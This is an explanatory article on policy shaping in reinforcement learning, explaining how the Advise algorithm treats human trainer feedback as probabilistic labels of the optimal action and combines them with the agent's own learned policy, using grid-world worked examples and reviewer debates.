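# Policy shaping: reading human feedback as labels of the optimal action

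## Human feedback as a reward or as a label

Policy shaping trains a machine learning agent, a program or robot that learns by trial and error, with the help of a person who watches it act and says "good" or "bad". The method treats each remark as evidence about whether the action was the right one, and makes the agent more or less likely to repeat the action accordingly. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name, along with an algorithm called Advise. The more common practice at the time was to turn each remark into a number and add it to the score that the agent tries to maximize. The two methods can produce quite different behavior from the same feedback.

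### The vocabulary, on a small grid

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions using a numerical score. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which is whatever the program records about the current situation. It takes an *action*, moves to a new state, and receives a *reward*, a number that can be zero or negative. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Most formulations also multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process.

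In this example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid with a goal in the top right corner. The state is the agent's cell, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the top middle cell, next to the goal, moving right has a Q-value of 10. Moving up hits the wall and wastes a step, so it is worth 9. Moving left or down leaves the agent two moves from the goal, so each is worth 8.1. In the center cell, up and right tie at 9. From the bottom left corner, the shortest route takes four moves, and the best Q-value is 7.29.

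The agent knows none of these numbers at the start. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with one entry per state and action and corrects an entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the table starts at zero and α is 0.5. The first time the agent reaches the goal from the top middle cell, the entry for that move rises to 5 and no other entry changes. The entry for the step before it, from the top left corner to the top middle cell, rises to 2.25 only when the agent takes that step on a later attempt. Value therefore spreads back from the goal about one cell at a time. This is a minor problem with nine cells, but even a six-by-six version of the arcade game Frogger, which Griffith and colleagues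 used in one test, has 33,360 states.

A person can shorten the agent's search. In interactive training, a *trainer* watches the agent and, after an action, presses a "good" button or a "bad" button, or does nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lists systems that take the same kind of judgment from speech, gestures and brain signals. The trainer must be able to judge how well the task is done but need not be able to do it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) supports this with an experiment in which the agent outperformed the people who had trained it.

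A press also gives the agent little information, because it comes after the action and concerns only that action. If the agent moves right in the top middle cell and hears "good", it knows what to do in that cell. If it moves left and hears "bad", it has ruled out only one of four moves.

### Two readings of one press

Suppose the agent stands in the bottom left corner, moves up, and the trainer presses "good". If the feedback is treated as a reward, the designer turns the press into a number, say 1, and adds it to the task reward. The learning algorithm is unchanged, so the agent now looks for behavior that brings in both task reward and praise, including praise it expects later. If the feedback is treated as a label, the press is evidence only about whether up is the right move in the bottom left corner, and the agent does not try to collect more of it. A second "good" for the same move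 makes the agent more confident that the move is right but does not increase its reward.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) models the two readings as two kinds of learner. The reward-maximizing learner sums feedback over time, adding the current signal, γ times the next one, γ² times the one after that, and so on, where γ is the discount factor. In each state it chooses the action with the largest sum. The action-feedback learner does not sum feedback. It takes positive feedback to mean that the action matches the behavior the teacher wants in that state, and negative feedback to mean that it does not. The two learners behave differently only if γ is large enough, because when γ is near zero the sum reduces to its first term.

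That dependence on the discount factor points to the problem with reading feedback as a reward. Moving up from the bottom left corner earns no immediate reward. A trainer praises the move because it leads toward the goal three moves later, so the praise already accounts for the future. It reflects how the Q-values rank, and an agent that treats it as a reward and then adds up future rewards counts the future twice. According to Najar and Chetouani, this point goes back to Dorigo and Colombetti, who set the discount factor to zero for trainer feedback in 1994, and Knox and Stone later compared several discount factors and also found that zero fit better.

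Reading feedback as labels has drawbacks too. The labels do not record how bad an action is, so bumping the wall in the top middle cell (9) and walking away from the goal (8.1) both earn a plain "bad". In a task with real hazards, a slip and a disaster would also get the same label. This reading also depends on the trainer's competence. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that mistakes arise only between what the trainer means and what the agent receives. If the trainer misunderstands the task, that assumption fails, and more labels will not correct the error.

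Experiments can help show which reading fits the way people actually give feedback. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, thirty-nine online workers trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without trampling the garden, on a grid the same size as the one above. After each move, the participant gave feedback on a scale that ran from a mild shock through scolding and praise to a few treats. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the label reading predicts. Only one person gave feedback suited to a reward-maximizer. Another seventeen judged the kind of tile instead of the move, rewarding a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door. The experiment therefore counts against the reward reading but only partly supports the label reading. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019),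 by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reports a longer series of experiments that included live training of both kinds of learner and found a strong bias toward using feedback as communication.

People also give feedback for reasons that neither reading covers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that users of a simulated robot gave it rewards in advance to steer its next action. An agent that applies such feedback to its last action credits the wrong action, whether it treats the feedback as a reward or as a label.

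### What is a "yes" worth?

Treating human feedback as a reward requires a numerical value, which the trainer's feedback does not supply. Griffith and colleagues argue that "yes, that's right" has no obvious translation into reward, and that earlier researchers chose the conversion by hand for each new task. Some used +1 and −1. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues that used +0.5 and −0.5, with silence as 0.

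In the grid, the value assigned to "good" can change which way the agent moves. Suppose the trainer mistakenly presses "good" whenever the agent moves left from the top middle cell. If "good" is worth 1, moving left is worth 9.1 and moving right is still worth 10, so the mistake does no harm. If "good" is worth 2, moving left is worth at least 10.1, and the agent moves away from the goal. The threshold of 1.9 depends on the goal's reward and the discount factor, not on the trainer. If the goal were worth 100, the threshold would be 19, even though the trainer pressed the same button and meant the same thing. A large value can also trap the agent in a reward loop, a cycle of actions that it repeats to collect positive feedback.

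Griffith and colleagues found that the best reward value for feedback differed between games. They compared Advise with methods that convert feedback into reward. To be fair to those methods, they tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 as the value of a "right" and kept whichever worked best with a perfect trainer. For reward shaping, which adds this value to the task's own reward, the best value was 100 in a small version of Pac-Man and 1 in a small version of Frogger. Both games give 500 points for winning and subtract 1 for each unit of time, so the scale of the task reward does not explain the difference. In Frogger, any larger value made the agent go in loops.

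The best value for praise also depends on the quality of the trainer. Action Biasing, another method in the paper's comparison, keeps praise out of the task reward and adds it to the agent's estimates only when the agent chooses an action. In Pac-Man, a value of 1,000 sped up learning when a simulated trainer gave feedback after half of the actions and was right 80 percent of the time. When the trainer gave feedback after every action but was right only 55 percent of the time, the same value made learning much slower than with no trainer, and the best value was zero, which means ignoring the trainer.

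Advise needs an estimate of the trainer's *consistency*, the probability C that a label is correct about the action, where 0.5 is pure noise. The designer may have to guess C, but it has a true value that depends on the trainer and does not change when the designer enlarges the game or changes its rewards. When feedback is treated as a reward, the designer has to choose how much a "yes" is worth, and that number has no true value.

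### Where feedback can enter a learner

A trainer's feedback can change the reward or a later stage of learning. A reinforcement learner typically turns rewards into Q-values, Q-values into a policy, and the policy into an action, and Najar and Chetouani classify the literature by which of these four the feedback changes.

An agent moves right into the goal from the top middle cell, and the trainer presses "good". In reward shaping, the press adds to the task's reward of 10, and the Q-learning update then passes the extra on to neighboring cells. In value shaping, the press raises the Q-value of that move directly and leaves the reward unchanged. In policy shaping, it raises the probability of moving right in that cell and leaves the agent's Q-values as learned from experience. In decision biasing, as Najar and Chetouani call it, the trainer only narrows the agent's options for the current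 step, for instance to two of the four moves. The agent stores nothing about the advice itself, though it learns from whatever happens next.

Their use of "policy shaping" is broad enough to include Action Biasing, which gives each button press a number but leaves the Q-values unchanged. In the narrower sense, which Griffith and colleagues intended, policy shaping means changing the action probabilities without turning the feedback into reward at any stage. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) extend Advise to several trainers at once and describe the practical advantage of policy shaping, which is that feedback influences behavior immediately rather than through a modified reward function.

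Recent classifications keep the distinction. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes policy shaping as guidance used alongside the reward, separate from methods that add to the reward or replace it. One replacement method is TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009), in which the agent builds a model of the trainer's feedback and picks the action the model rates highest. Bahrpeyma also notes that the support for Advise is empirical, and that no theorem guarantees the agent will still find the best policy for the original task.

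In the original Advise paper, Griffith and colleagues write that feedback "is not an evaluative reward, but is a label on the optimality of actions". The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues likewise describes Advise as treating feedback as direct policy labels. Their 2021 survey instead lists Advise under feedback as reward and describes the algorithm as using feedback for its reward signal, but the formulas printed with that description contain no such reward. They convert the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels into a probability, then multiply it by the agent's own action probabilities.

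Shane Griffith, Kaushik Subramanian, Jonathan Scholz, Charles Isbell and Andrea Thomaz wrote *Policy Shaping* (2013) at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two of them had already worked with human feedback as a reward. Isbell had worked on Cobot, a software agent in the online community LambdaMOO that learned from its users' rewards and punishments. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* (2001) that it received 3,171 such events from 254 people over five months. Thomaz had run the user studies with Breazeal. Knox and Stone had tried eight ways of combining feedback with task reward and found that the two most reliable, Action Biasing and Control Sharing, acted on the agent's choice of action and not on its reward. Both methods still began by turning each press into a number. Advise, the method in the 2013 paper, skips that step. It uses the labels to compute the probability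 that each action is the right one, and the agent combines those probabilities with what it has learned from the task.

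## How Advise turns labels into probabilities

Advise counts the trainer's "good" and "bad" labels for every action in every state. It calculates the probability that an action is optimal from the trainer's consistency, C, and the *label difference*, Δ, which is the number of "good" labels minus the number of "bad" ones. One version of the calculation uses only the action's own labels, and the other assumes that each state has exactly one optimal action.

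### Judging one action by its own labels

Suppose a trainer with C = 0.8 labels the rightward move from the top middle cell of the grid. Before any label arrives, Griffith and colleagues give a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses, that the move is optimal and that it is not. If the move is optimal, a label on it is "good" with probability 0.8 and "bad" with probability 0.2. If it is not optimal, the two probabilities swap.

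Suppose the trainer presses "good" twice and "bad" once. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one press doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next, the probabilities of the three presses multiply. The probability of these presses is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the move is optimal and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it is suboptimal. Because the two hypotheses started out equally likely, Bayes' rule weights them only by these probabilities, so the probability that the move is optimal is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8.

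With u "good" labels and v "bad" ones, the same steps give

P(optimal) = C^u (1−C)^v / [C^u (1−C)^v + C^v (1−C)^u]

The labels could have arrived in several orders, but the number of possible orders is the same under both hypotheses and cancels. Dividing the top and bottom by C^v (1−C)^v leaves only the difference between the counts:

P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

This is the *per-action formula*. At C = 0.8, it gives an action with no labels a probability of 0.5. An action with one more "good" label than "bad" gets 0.8, two more gives 0.94, and three more gives 0.98. An action with one more "bad" label than "good" gets 0.2. In the example, the "bad" label cancels one of the two "good" ones, so the result is the same as for a single "good" label.

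The formula becomes simpler when written as odds, the probability that the action is optimal divided by the probability that it is not:

odds = (C / (1−C))^Δ

Each additional "good" multiplies the odds by C/(1−C), which is 4 at C = 0.8 and about 1.22 at C = 0.55. Each "good" therefore adds w = log(C/(1−C)) to the log-odds, and each "bad" subtracts it. In natural logarithms, w is 1.39 at C = 0.8 and 0.20 at C = 0.55, so one label from a trainer with C = 0.8 provides as much evidence as about seven from a trainer with C = 0.55.

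The same weight appears in the theory of voting. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) derives it for independent voters of equal accuracy p choosing between two answers, where the evidence for one answer is log(p/(1−p)) times its net vote. When voters differ in accuracy, the best rule weights each vote by the log-odds of that voter being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), who assumed that the accuracies are known. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that the same weights are optimal for combining several language models' answers to a question with two possible answers. In Advise, the voters are successive labels from one trainer. They all have the same accuracy and so the same weight, which makes a simple count enough.

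Advise also assumes that a trainer is equally likely to call a wrong action "good" and a right one "bad". It uses a single C for both mistakes, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a coarse way of accounting for human error. Suppose a lenient trainer praises 90 percent of optimal actions and 40 percent of the others. A "good" then multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while a "bad" divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. One of each no longer cancels out, so Δ alone is no longer enough to compute the probability.

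### When exactly one action is optimal

The per-action formula does not use the trainer's labels on the other moves in the same cell. If the trainer has praised left and right equally, the formula rates both as probably optimal. Griffith and colleagues also consider a trainer who has one optimal action in mind per state, and their algorithm makes this assumption. Under it, a label on one move is also evidence about all the others.

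With four moves there are four hypotheses, one for each move that might be the optimal one. To test the hypothesis that move a is optimal, treat every "good" on a as a correct label and every "bad" on a as an error. For each other move, do the reverse. The probability of all the labels in the cell is then proportional to

C^u(a) (1−C)^v(a) × the product over every other move j of C^v(j) (1−C)^u(j)

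Every hypothesis contains the factor C(1−C) once for each "bad" label in the cell, whichever move received it. That factor cancels in the comparison, and with equal starting probabilities for the four hypotheses the result is

P(a is the optimal action) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1−C)^S(a)

Here S(a) is the sum of the label differences of all the other actions, and ∝ means "proportional to". The agent computes the expression for each action and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. This *single-optimum formula* gives the feedback policy, the action probabilities based on the labels before the agent takes its own experience into account.

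The formula looks as though each action needs a separate sum, but it has a simpler form. Let T be the sum of the label differences over all the actions in the state, so that S(a) = T − Δ(a). The expression becomes (C/(1−C))^Δ(a) × (1−C)^T, and the last factor is the same for every action. What remains is

P(a is the optimal action) ∝ (C/(1−C))^Δ(a) = e^(w Δ(a))

with the same w = log(C/(1−C)) as before. This is a *softmax*, a common way of turning scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Erskine and colleagues write Advise in this shorter form. It shows what a label does to the choice between any two actions: one more "good" for an action multiplies its odds against each of its rivals by C/(1−C), however many rivals there are and whatever their labels.

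### A worked example

In the top middle cell, suppose right has Δ = 2, up has Δ = 1 because the trainer once praised a bump into the wall by mistake, left has no labels, and down has Δ = −1. At C = 0.8, the single-optimum formula gives these moves weights of 4², 4¹, 4⁰ and 4⁻¹, or 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. Dividing each weight by their sum, 21.25, gives the probabilities. The last two columns show the per-action formula's results for the same labels, first unscaled and then rescaled to sum to one.

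| Move | Δ | Single-optimum, C = 0.8 | Single-optimum, C = 0.55 | Per-action, C = 0.8 | Per-action rescaled, C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Up | 1 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Down | −1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With a reliable trainer, the single-optimum formula sends the agent right three times out of four. With a trainer who is correct 55 percent of the time, the same labels leave each action's probability close to its initial 0.25.

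Both formulas rank the actions in the same order, but the rescaled per-action version is much flatter. Before rescaling, it gives an unlabeled action a probability of 0.5 and no action more than 1, so "good" labels alone can never make an action more than twice as likely as an unlabeled one. With four moves and labels on only one of them, that move's probability stays below 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.4, however many "good" labels it gets. It can go higher only if other moves get "bad" labels. Under the single-optimum formula, three "good" labels on one move at C = 0.8 already raise its probability to 0.96.

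### Do the two formulas contradict each other?

One of the paper's reviewers objected that its two formulas conflict. Griffith and colleagues first state that the optimality of an action is independent of the labels on the other actions, which leads to the per-action formula, and then introduce a formula that depends on those labels. In their reply, they did not address the conflict directly but answered a related question from another reviewer, who found it too strong to assume that people know only one optimal action. They said that Advise can work with either assumption, and that assuming a single optimum gets more information from each label because "a yes to one action is a no to other actions".

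The mathematics supports that answer. The per-action formula treats each of the four moves as a separate question, with a 50:50 chance of being optimal before any label arrives. It allows several moves to be optimal. It also allows none to be, which is impossible because some move is always at least as good as the rest. Before any label arrives, the probability that no move is optimal is 1/16, and the probability that exactly one is optimal is 1/4. If we add the information that exactly one move is optimal, the probability that it is move a becomes proportional to the per-action probability of a multiplied by the probabilities that the other moves are suboptimal. After cancellation, each move's weight is its per-action odds, which are 16, 4, 1 and 0.25 in the example. The single-optimum formula uses the same weights, so it is the per-action formula with the added condition that exactly one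 move is optimal. The reviewer was right that the two formulas make different assumptions, and a program should not use one for some actions and the other for the rest.

The two formulas also start from different probabilities. With four moves, the single-optimum formula gives each move 1/4 and the per-action formula gives each 1/2. After one "good" label at C = 0.8, with the other moves unlabeled, the single-optimum formula gives the labeled move 4/7, or about 0.57, and the per-action formula gives it 0.8. Someone who reads the per-action number as the chance that the move is the single best one will therefore be too confident.

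Later work has used both formulas. A short version of the Advise paper gives only the single-optimum formula, and Erskine and colleagues build on it. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, use the per-action formula with C = 0.7 and state the 50:50 starting point. So do Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*. They train a neural network to estimate each action's probability separately, since any number of actions may be optimal.

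### Ties between good actions

The difference matters most where two actions are equally good, as up and right are in the center cell of the grid. If the trainer praises each of them three times and says nothing about left and down, the single-optimum formula at C = 0.8 assigns a probability of 0.49 to each praised action. The even split represents uncertainty about which move is the optimal one, and the agent picks between them at random, which is harmless. If the trainer praises up five times and right three times, the split becomes 0.94 to 0.06. The agent then rarely moves right, which is also harmless because up is just as good.

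Labels can steer the agent away from winning moves when the trainer accepts only one of the good moves and calls the others "bad". Cederborg and colleagues saw this happen with an oracle, a simulated trainer that judged moves in Pac-Man against one winning policy and marked moves as bad because they differed from it. Agents that learned from the labels of 26 human volunteers scored higher than agents that learned from the oracle's, possibly because people do not discourage other ways to win.

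Griffith and colleagues avoided ties in their tests. Where a state had several optimal actions, they added a reward of −10 to all but one, in games where winning earns 500. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how the single-optimum formula handles real ties. They defended assuming a single optimum by arguing that a person who sees several optimal actions would still choose one of them far more often than the others. They added that even if the trainer praises several, those actions still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly.

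### How many labels are enough?

Under the per-action formula, an action is at least 95 percent likely to be optimal when its odds reach 19 to 1. The lead of "good" over "bad" labels needed for this is the smallest whole number Δ for which (C/(1−C))^Δ is at least 19.

The trainer must give more labels than the required lead, because mistakes cancel correct labels. On an optimal action, a label raises Δ by one with probability C and lowers it by one with probability 1 − C, so Δ grows by 2C − 1 per label on average. Dividing the required lead by 2C − 1 gives the average number of labels before Δ first reaches that lead. The last column of the table shows the lead that the single-optimum formula requires when the state has four actions and the other three have no labels.

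| Consistency C | Factor per label | Lead for 95% (per-action) | Average labels to reach it | Lead for 95% (single-optimum, four actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 15 | 150 | 21 |

The number of labels needed rises steeply as C approaches 0.5, because a less reliable trainer has to build a larger lead and builds it more slowly. Lowering C from 0.8 to 0.55 multiplies the lead by five and the number of labels by thirty. These counts are for a single action in a single state, and a label there gives no information about any other action or state. The six-by-six version of Frogger has 33,360 states, so five labels on the best action in each would take 166,800 labels. That is one reason Advise works alongside the agent's own learning. Wei and colleagues point out that in a continuous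 state space, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, a trainer will hardly ever label the same state twice. Their network generalizes from labeled states to similar ones, and their training procedure also assumes that a label is right with probability C.

Griffith and colleagues claim that, given enough time, the labels should be enough for the agent to choose the optimal policy with probability 1.0, if the trainer gives at least occasional feedback and C is not 0.5. The argument is that the average lead grows in proportion to the number of labels, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. At C = 0.55, an optimal action has an average lead of 15 after 150 labels, but the "bad" labels still outnumber the "good" ones about one time in ten. After 1,500 labels the average lead is 150, and this happens about one time in 20,000.

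Feedback from a trainer who is wrong more often than right is also informative. At C = 0.2, w is −1.39, so a "good" lowers the odds that the action is optimal by the same factor as a "good" at C = 0.8 raises them. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) confirmed this with simulated trainers in Pac-Man. When the agent estimated each trainer's consistency as it learned, trainers at 0.2 and 0.8 helped it about equally, and trainers further from 0.5 helped it more. When the agent instead assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer, its performance suffered severely where that was wrong.

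So the agent must know C, or at least have a good estimate of it. Suppose the true value is 0.55 and the designer sets 0.8. A lead of three "good" labels then yields a probability of 0.98 instead of the correct 0.65. The labels can contain evidence of such a mistake, but the formula ignores it because it uses only the difference Δ between the counts. A record of 51 "good" and 49 "bad" labels has Δ = 2, as does a record of two "good" and no "bad" labels, so at C = 0.8 both give 0.94. But a trainer who is right 80 percent of the time would almost never split a hundred labels so evenly, so the first record is strong evidence that C is closer to 0.5.

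Advise also assumes that a person's labeling errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues call this an approximation, because a person who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again. When that happens, Advise counts a hundred labels based on the same misconception as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

A trainer can also deliberately change what a label means. In one reviewer's example, a trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Labels from the earlier stages stay in the tally. If touching the chain has earned ten "good" labels and pulling it three, the single-optimum formula at C = 0.8 makes touching 4⁷, or 16,384, times as likely as pulling. Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels guide exploration in such a case, and that the agent's own learning from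 the task reward should produce the right behavior once the shaping stops.

### Is the label difference a value in disguise?

The reviewer who had raised the conflict between the formulas also disputed the paper's central claim, that Advise does not convert feedback into a reward or a value. The reviewer argued that counting labels to compute Δ does convert them into values. Griffith and colleagues accepted that Δ is a value in the sense that it is used to estimate how likely an action should be. They replied that Advise does not use Δ to compute a value in the reinforcement learning sense, such as a Q-value, and that Δ does not interact directly with the values inside the learning algorithm.

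The softmax form partly supports the reviewer. In Cederborg and colleagues' experiments, the agent's own policy made the probability of an action proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's Q-value and τ is a tuned constant. The feedback policy has the same form, with wΔ in place of Q/τ. Najar and Chetouani's description of Advise as converting feedback into categorical information rather than a scalar fits the individual labels better than their total, which is a single number per action.

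The reply is more convincing about how Advise uses that number. Q-learning passes a high value back to the states that lead to it, whereas Advise applies Δ only in the state where the trainer gave the labels. The weight Advise gives each "good", log(C/(1−C)), can also be interpreted directly, and a designer can check it by counting how often the trainer is right. Griffith and colleagues told the reviewers that Advise is most similar in principle to methods like Action Biasing, and that its main innovation is the probabilistic interpretation, which removes the tuning parameters that equate feedback with a reward.

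## Combining the labels with the agent's own learning

An Advise agent learns from the task reward while it collects labels, so in every state it has two sets of action probabilities. The feedback policy, π_F, comes from the labels. The *reward policy*, π_R, comes from the agent's own experience of the task. To act, the agent multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

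π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

The *product rule* multiplies two factors, and each must be the probability that the action is the best one in that state. A plain Q-table cannot supply that probability, because an entry of 9 looks the same whether the agent has tried the action once or a thousand times.

### One decision from start to finish

Griffith and colleagues therefore paired Advise with Bayesian Q-learning (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998), which keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value instead of a single estimate. The method assumes that the total discounted reward after an action varies from attempt to attempt according to a normal distribution whose mean is the Q-value. The agent knows neither the mean nor the spread, so it stores four numbers that describe its beliefs about both (a *normal-gamma distribution*). The two that matter most here are μ, the current best guess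 of the mean, and λ, a weight for how many observations that guess is worth.

If the current guess μ counts as λ observations, an observed total reward x moves it to (λμ + x)/(λ + 1). For example, a total of 10 moves a guess of 4 to 7 if the guess counts as one observation, but only to 4.6 if it counts as nine. The distribution also narrows as observations accumulate. The agent sees only one reward and the next state, so the algorithm estimates the rest of the total from the agent's current beliefs about that state.

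To get the reward policy, the agent draws one random Q-value from each action's distribution and notes which action has the highest value. It repeats this for many rounds, and the share of rounds in which an action comes out highest estimates the probability that it is optimal. Dearden and colleagues could stop after one round, because taking the action with the highest value already selects each action with the right probability, but the product rule uses the probabilities themselves.

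Suppose the agent is in the top middle cell of the grid, early in training. In a few lucky attempts it went left and still reached the goal quickly, so left is the best action in 500 of 1,000 draws, right in 300, and up and down in 100 each. The labels are the same as in the earlier example.

| Move | Reward policy | Feedback policy, C = 0.8 | Merged, C = 0.8 | Feedback policy, C = 0.55 | Merged, C = 0.55 |
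|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Up | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Left | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Down | 0.10 | 0.01 | <0.01 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the more reliable trainer, the agent moves right 84 percent of the time, although its own experience favored left. The trainer's mistaken praise for moving up loses most of its effect because the agent's experience provides little support for that action. With the C = 0.55 trainer, the agent still favors left.

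Neither factor reflects how much better one action might be than another. Dearden and colleagues point out that sampling considers only the chance that an action is best, so it treats two actions with the same chance alike, even when one could turn out to be far better than expected. Labels have the same limitation, and multiplying the two factors does not remove it.

### Independent errors and a shared starting point

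Multiplying the two policies is the correct way to combine them if the labels and the rewards are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know which action is best, the labels don't help us predict the rewards, or vice versa. This is a weaker condition than plain independence, which does not hold here because labels and rewards both tend to favor the best action. *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), the technical note by astronomers that Griffith and colleagues cite for the rule, illustrates the difference with two measurements of the same star's brightness. Each measurement helps to predict the other unless we already know the true brightness, because then only their separate noise remains.

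A simulated trainer with random errors satisfies the condition by construction, but a person may not. Suppose the agent moves left, reaches the goal through luck, and the trainer presses "good" because it worked. The lucky run has raised the agent's estimate for left and produced a label for left, so the product counts it twice. Trainers avoid this problem when they judge moves from their knowledge of the map rather than by the score.

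The rule also needs a correction that the 2013 formula leaves out. Write O for the hypothesis that an action is optimal, h for the labels and τ for the agent's experience. Under conditional independence, Bayes' rule gives

P(O | h, τ) ∝ P(h | O) × P(τ | O) × P(O)

where P(O) is the *prior*, the probability before any evidence. The two policies that the agent multiplies are P(O | h) and P(O | τ), and each already contains the prior once. Their product contains it twice, so one copy has to come out:

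P(O | h, τ) ∝ P(O | h) × P(O | τ) / P(O)

Erskine and colleagues derive this form for Advise. Bailer-Jones and Smith give the same formula for two sources, and for N sources they divide by the prior N − 1 times.

Suppose a designer starts both policies from a rule of thumb that gives right a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three moves 0.1. Before any label arrives or the agent moves, the combined probability of right should still be 0.7. Multiplying the policies without the division gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.03), or 0.94, so the agent becomes much more confident without learning anything. If all actions start out equally likely, P(O) is the same for each and cancels in the rescaling, so Griffith and colleagues' formula is correct. Erskine and colleagues also assume equally likely actions, with a prior of 1/N for N actions.

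Another way to avoid double counting is to use the reward policy itself as the prior and update it with the labels. Erskine and colleagues do this when the agent picks its actions. For one trainer with a known C, this method again gives the product rule and counts the starting assumptions only once.

### Does the product weight both sources equally?

One of the 2013 paper's reviewers objected that multiplying the two probabilities gives them equal weight even if one is less reliable, and suggested using C to judge the reliability of the human feedback. Griffith and colleagues replied that they were not sure they understood the comment, because the formulation already does this. C sets how peaked the feedback policy is, and the precision of the agent's Q-value distributions sets how peaked the reward policy is. If C is near one half, the merged policy is nearly the reward policy.

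The reply is right about the arithmetic. Multiplying a distribution by a uniform one leaves it unchanged, and a sharper distribution has more influence on the product, as the two merged columns of the table show. The same holds for continuous actions such as a steering angle. If the agent's policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the advice is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.25, their product has mean 0.8, because the advice is four times as precise and so gets four times the weight.

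Still, the reviewer's worry has some force, because each distribution has to represent its own uncertainty accurately. Griffith and colleagues concede that Bayesian Q-learning only approximates this uncertainty and converges too quickly, so the reward policy becomes confident too soon. To compensate, they tuned an exploration parameter θ by hand until the learner performed close to optimally, which took a value of 0.5 in Pac-Man and 0.0001 in Frogger. Advise needs only C on the human side, but the balance between the two sources also depends on θ, which differs between the two games by a factor of 5,000. Dearden and colleagues, who developed Bayesian Q-learning, say one likely source of error is that it treats its beliefs about different actions and states as independent, although the values of neighboring states depend on one another.

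Some later designs add an explicit weight. *PrefPoE* (2025) multiplies two normal curves over continuous actions, one from the main policy and one from a learned preference network, and scales the precision of the preference curve by a number between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 would move the center in the steering example above from 0.8 to 0.67. Such a weight is useful when the stated precision may be unreliable, but someone has to choose the weight's value.

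### When wrong labels override the reward

In their study with human volunteers, Cederborg and colleagues used the product rule with ordinary Q-learning. The reward policy chose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), a method called *Boltzmann exploration*. The *temperature* τ sets how strongly the agent prefers actions with higher Q-values. The researchers set it to 1.5, the value that worked best without any trainer.

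These probabilities depend on the size of the gap between Q-values, not on how sure the agent is of them. Suppose two moves have Q-values that differ by 5, which in Pac-Man is roughly the effect of one wasted move when the 500-point win is some 22 moves away. The Boltzmann odds in favor of the better move are e^(5/1.5), or about 28 to 1. Now suppose the trainer has wrongly given the worse move three more "good" labels than "bad" ones, and has not labeled the better move. At C = 0.8, the single-optimum formula gives odds of 4³, or 64 to 1, for the worse move. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives odds of 28 to 64 for the better move, so the agent takes it only about 30 percent of the time.

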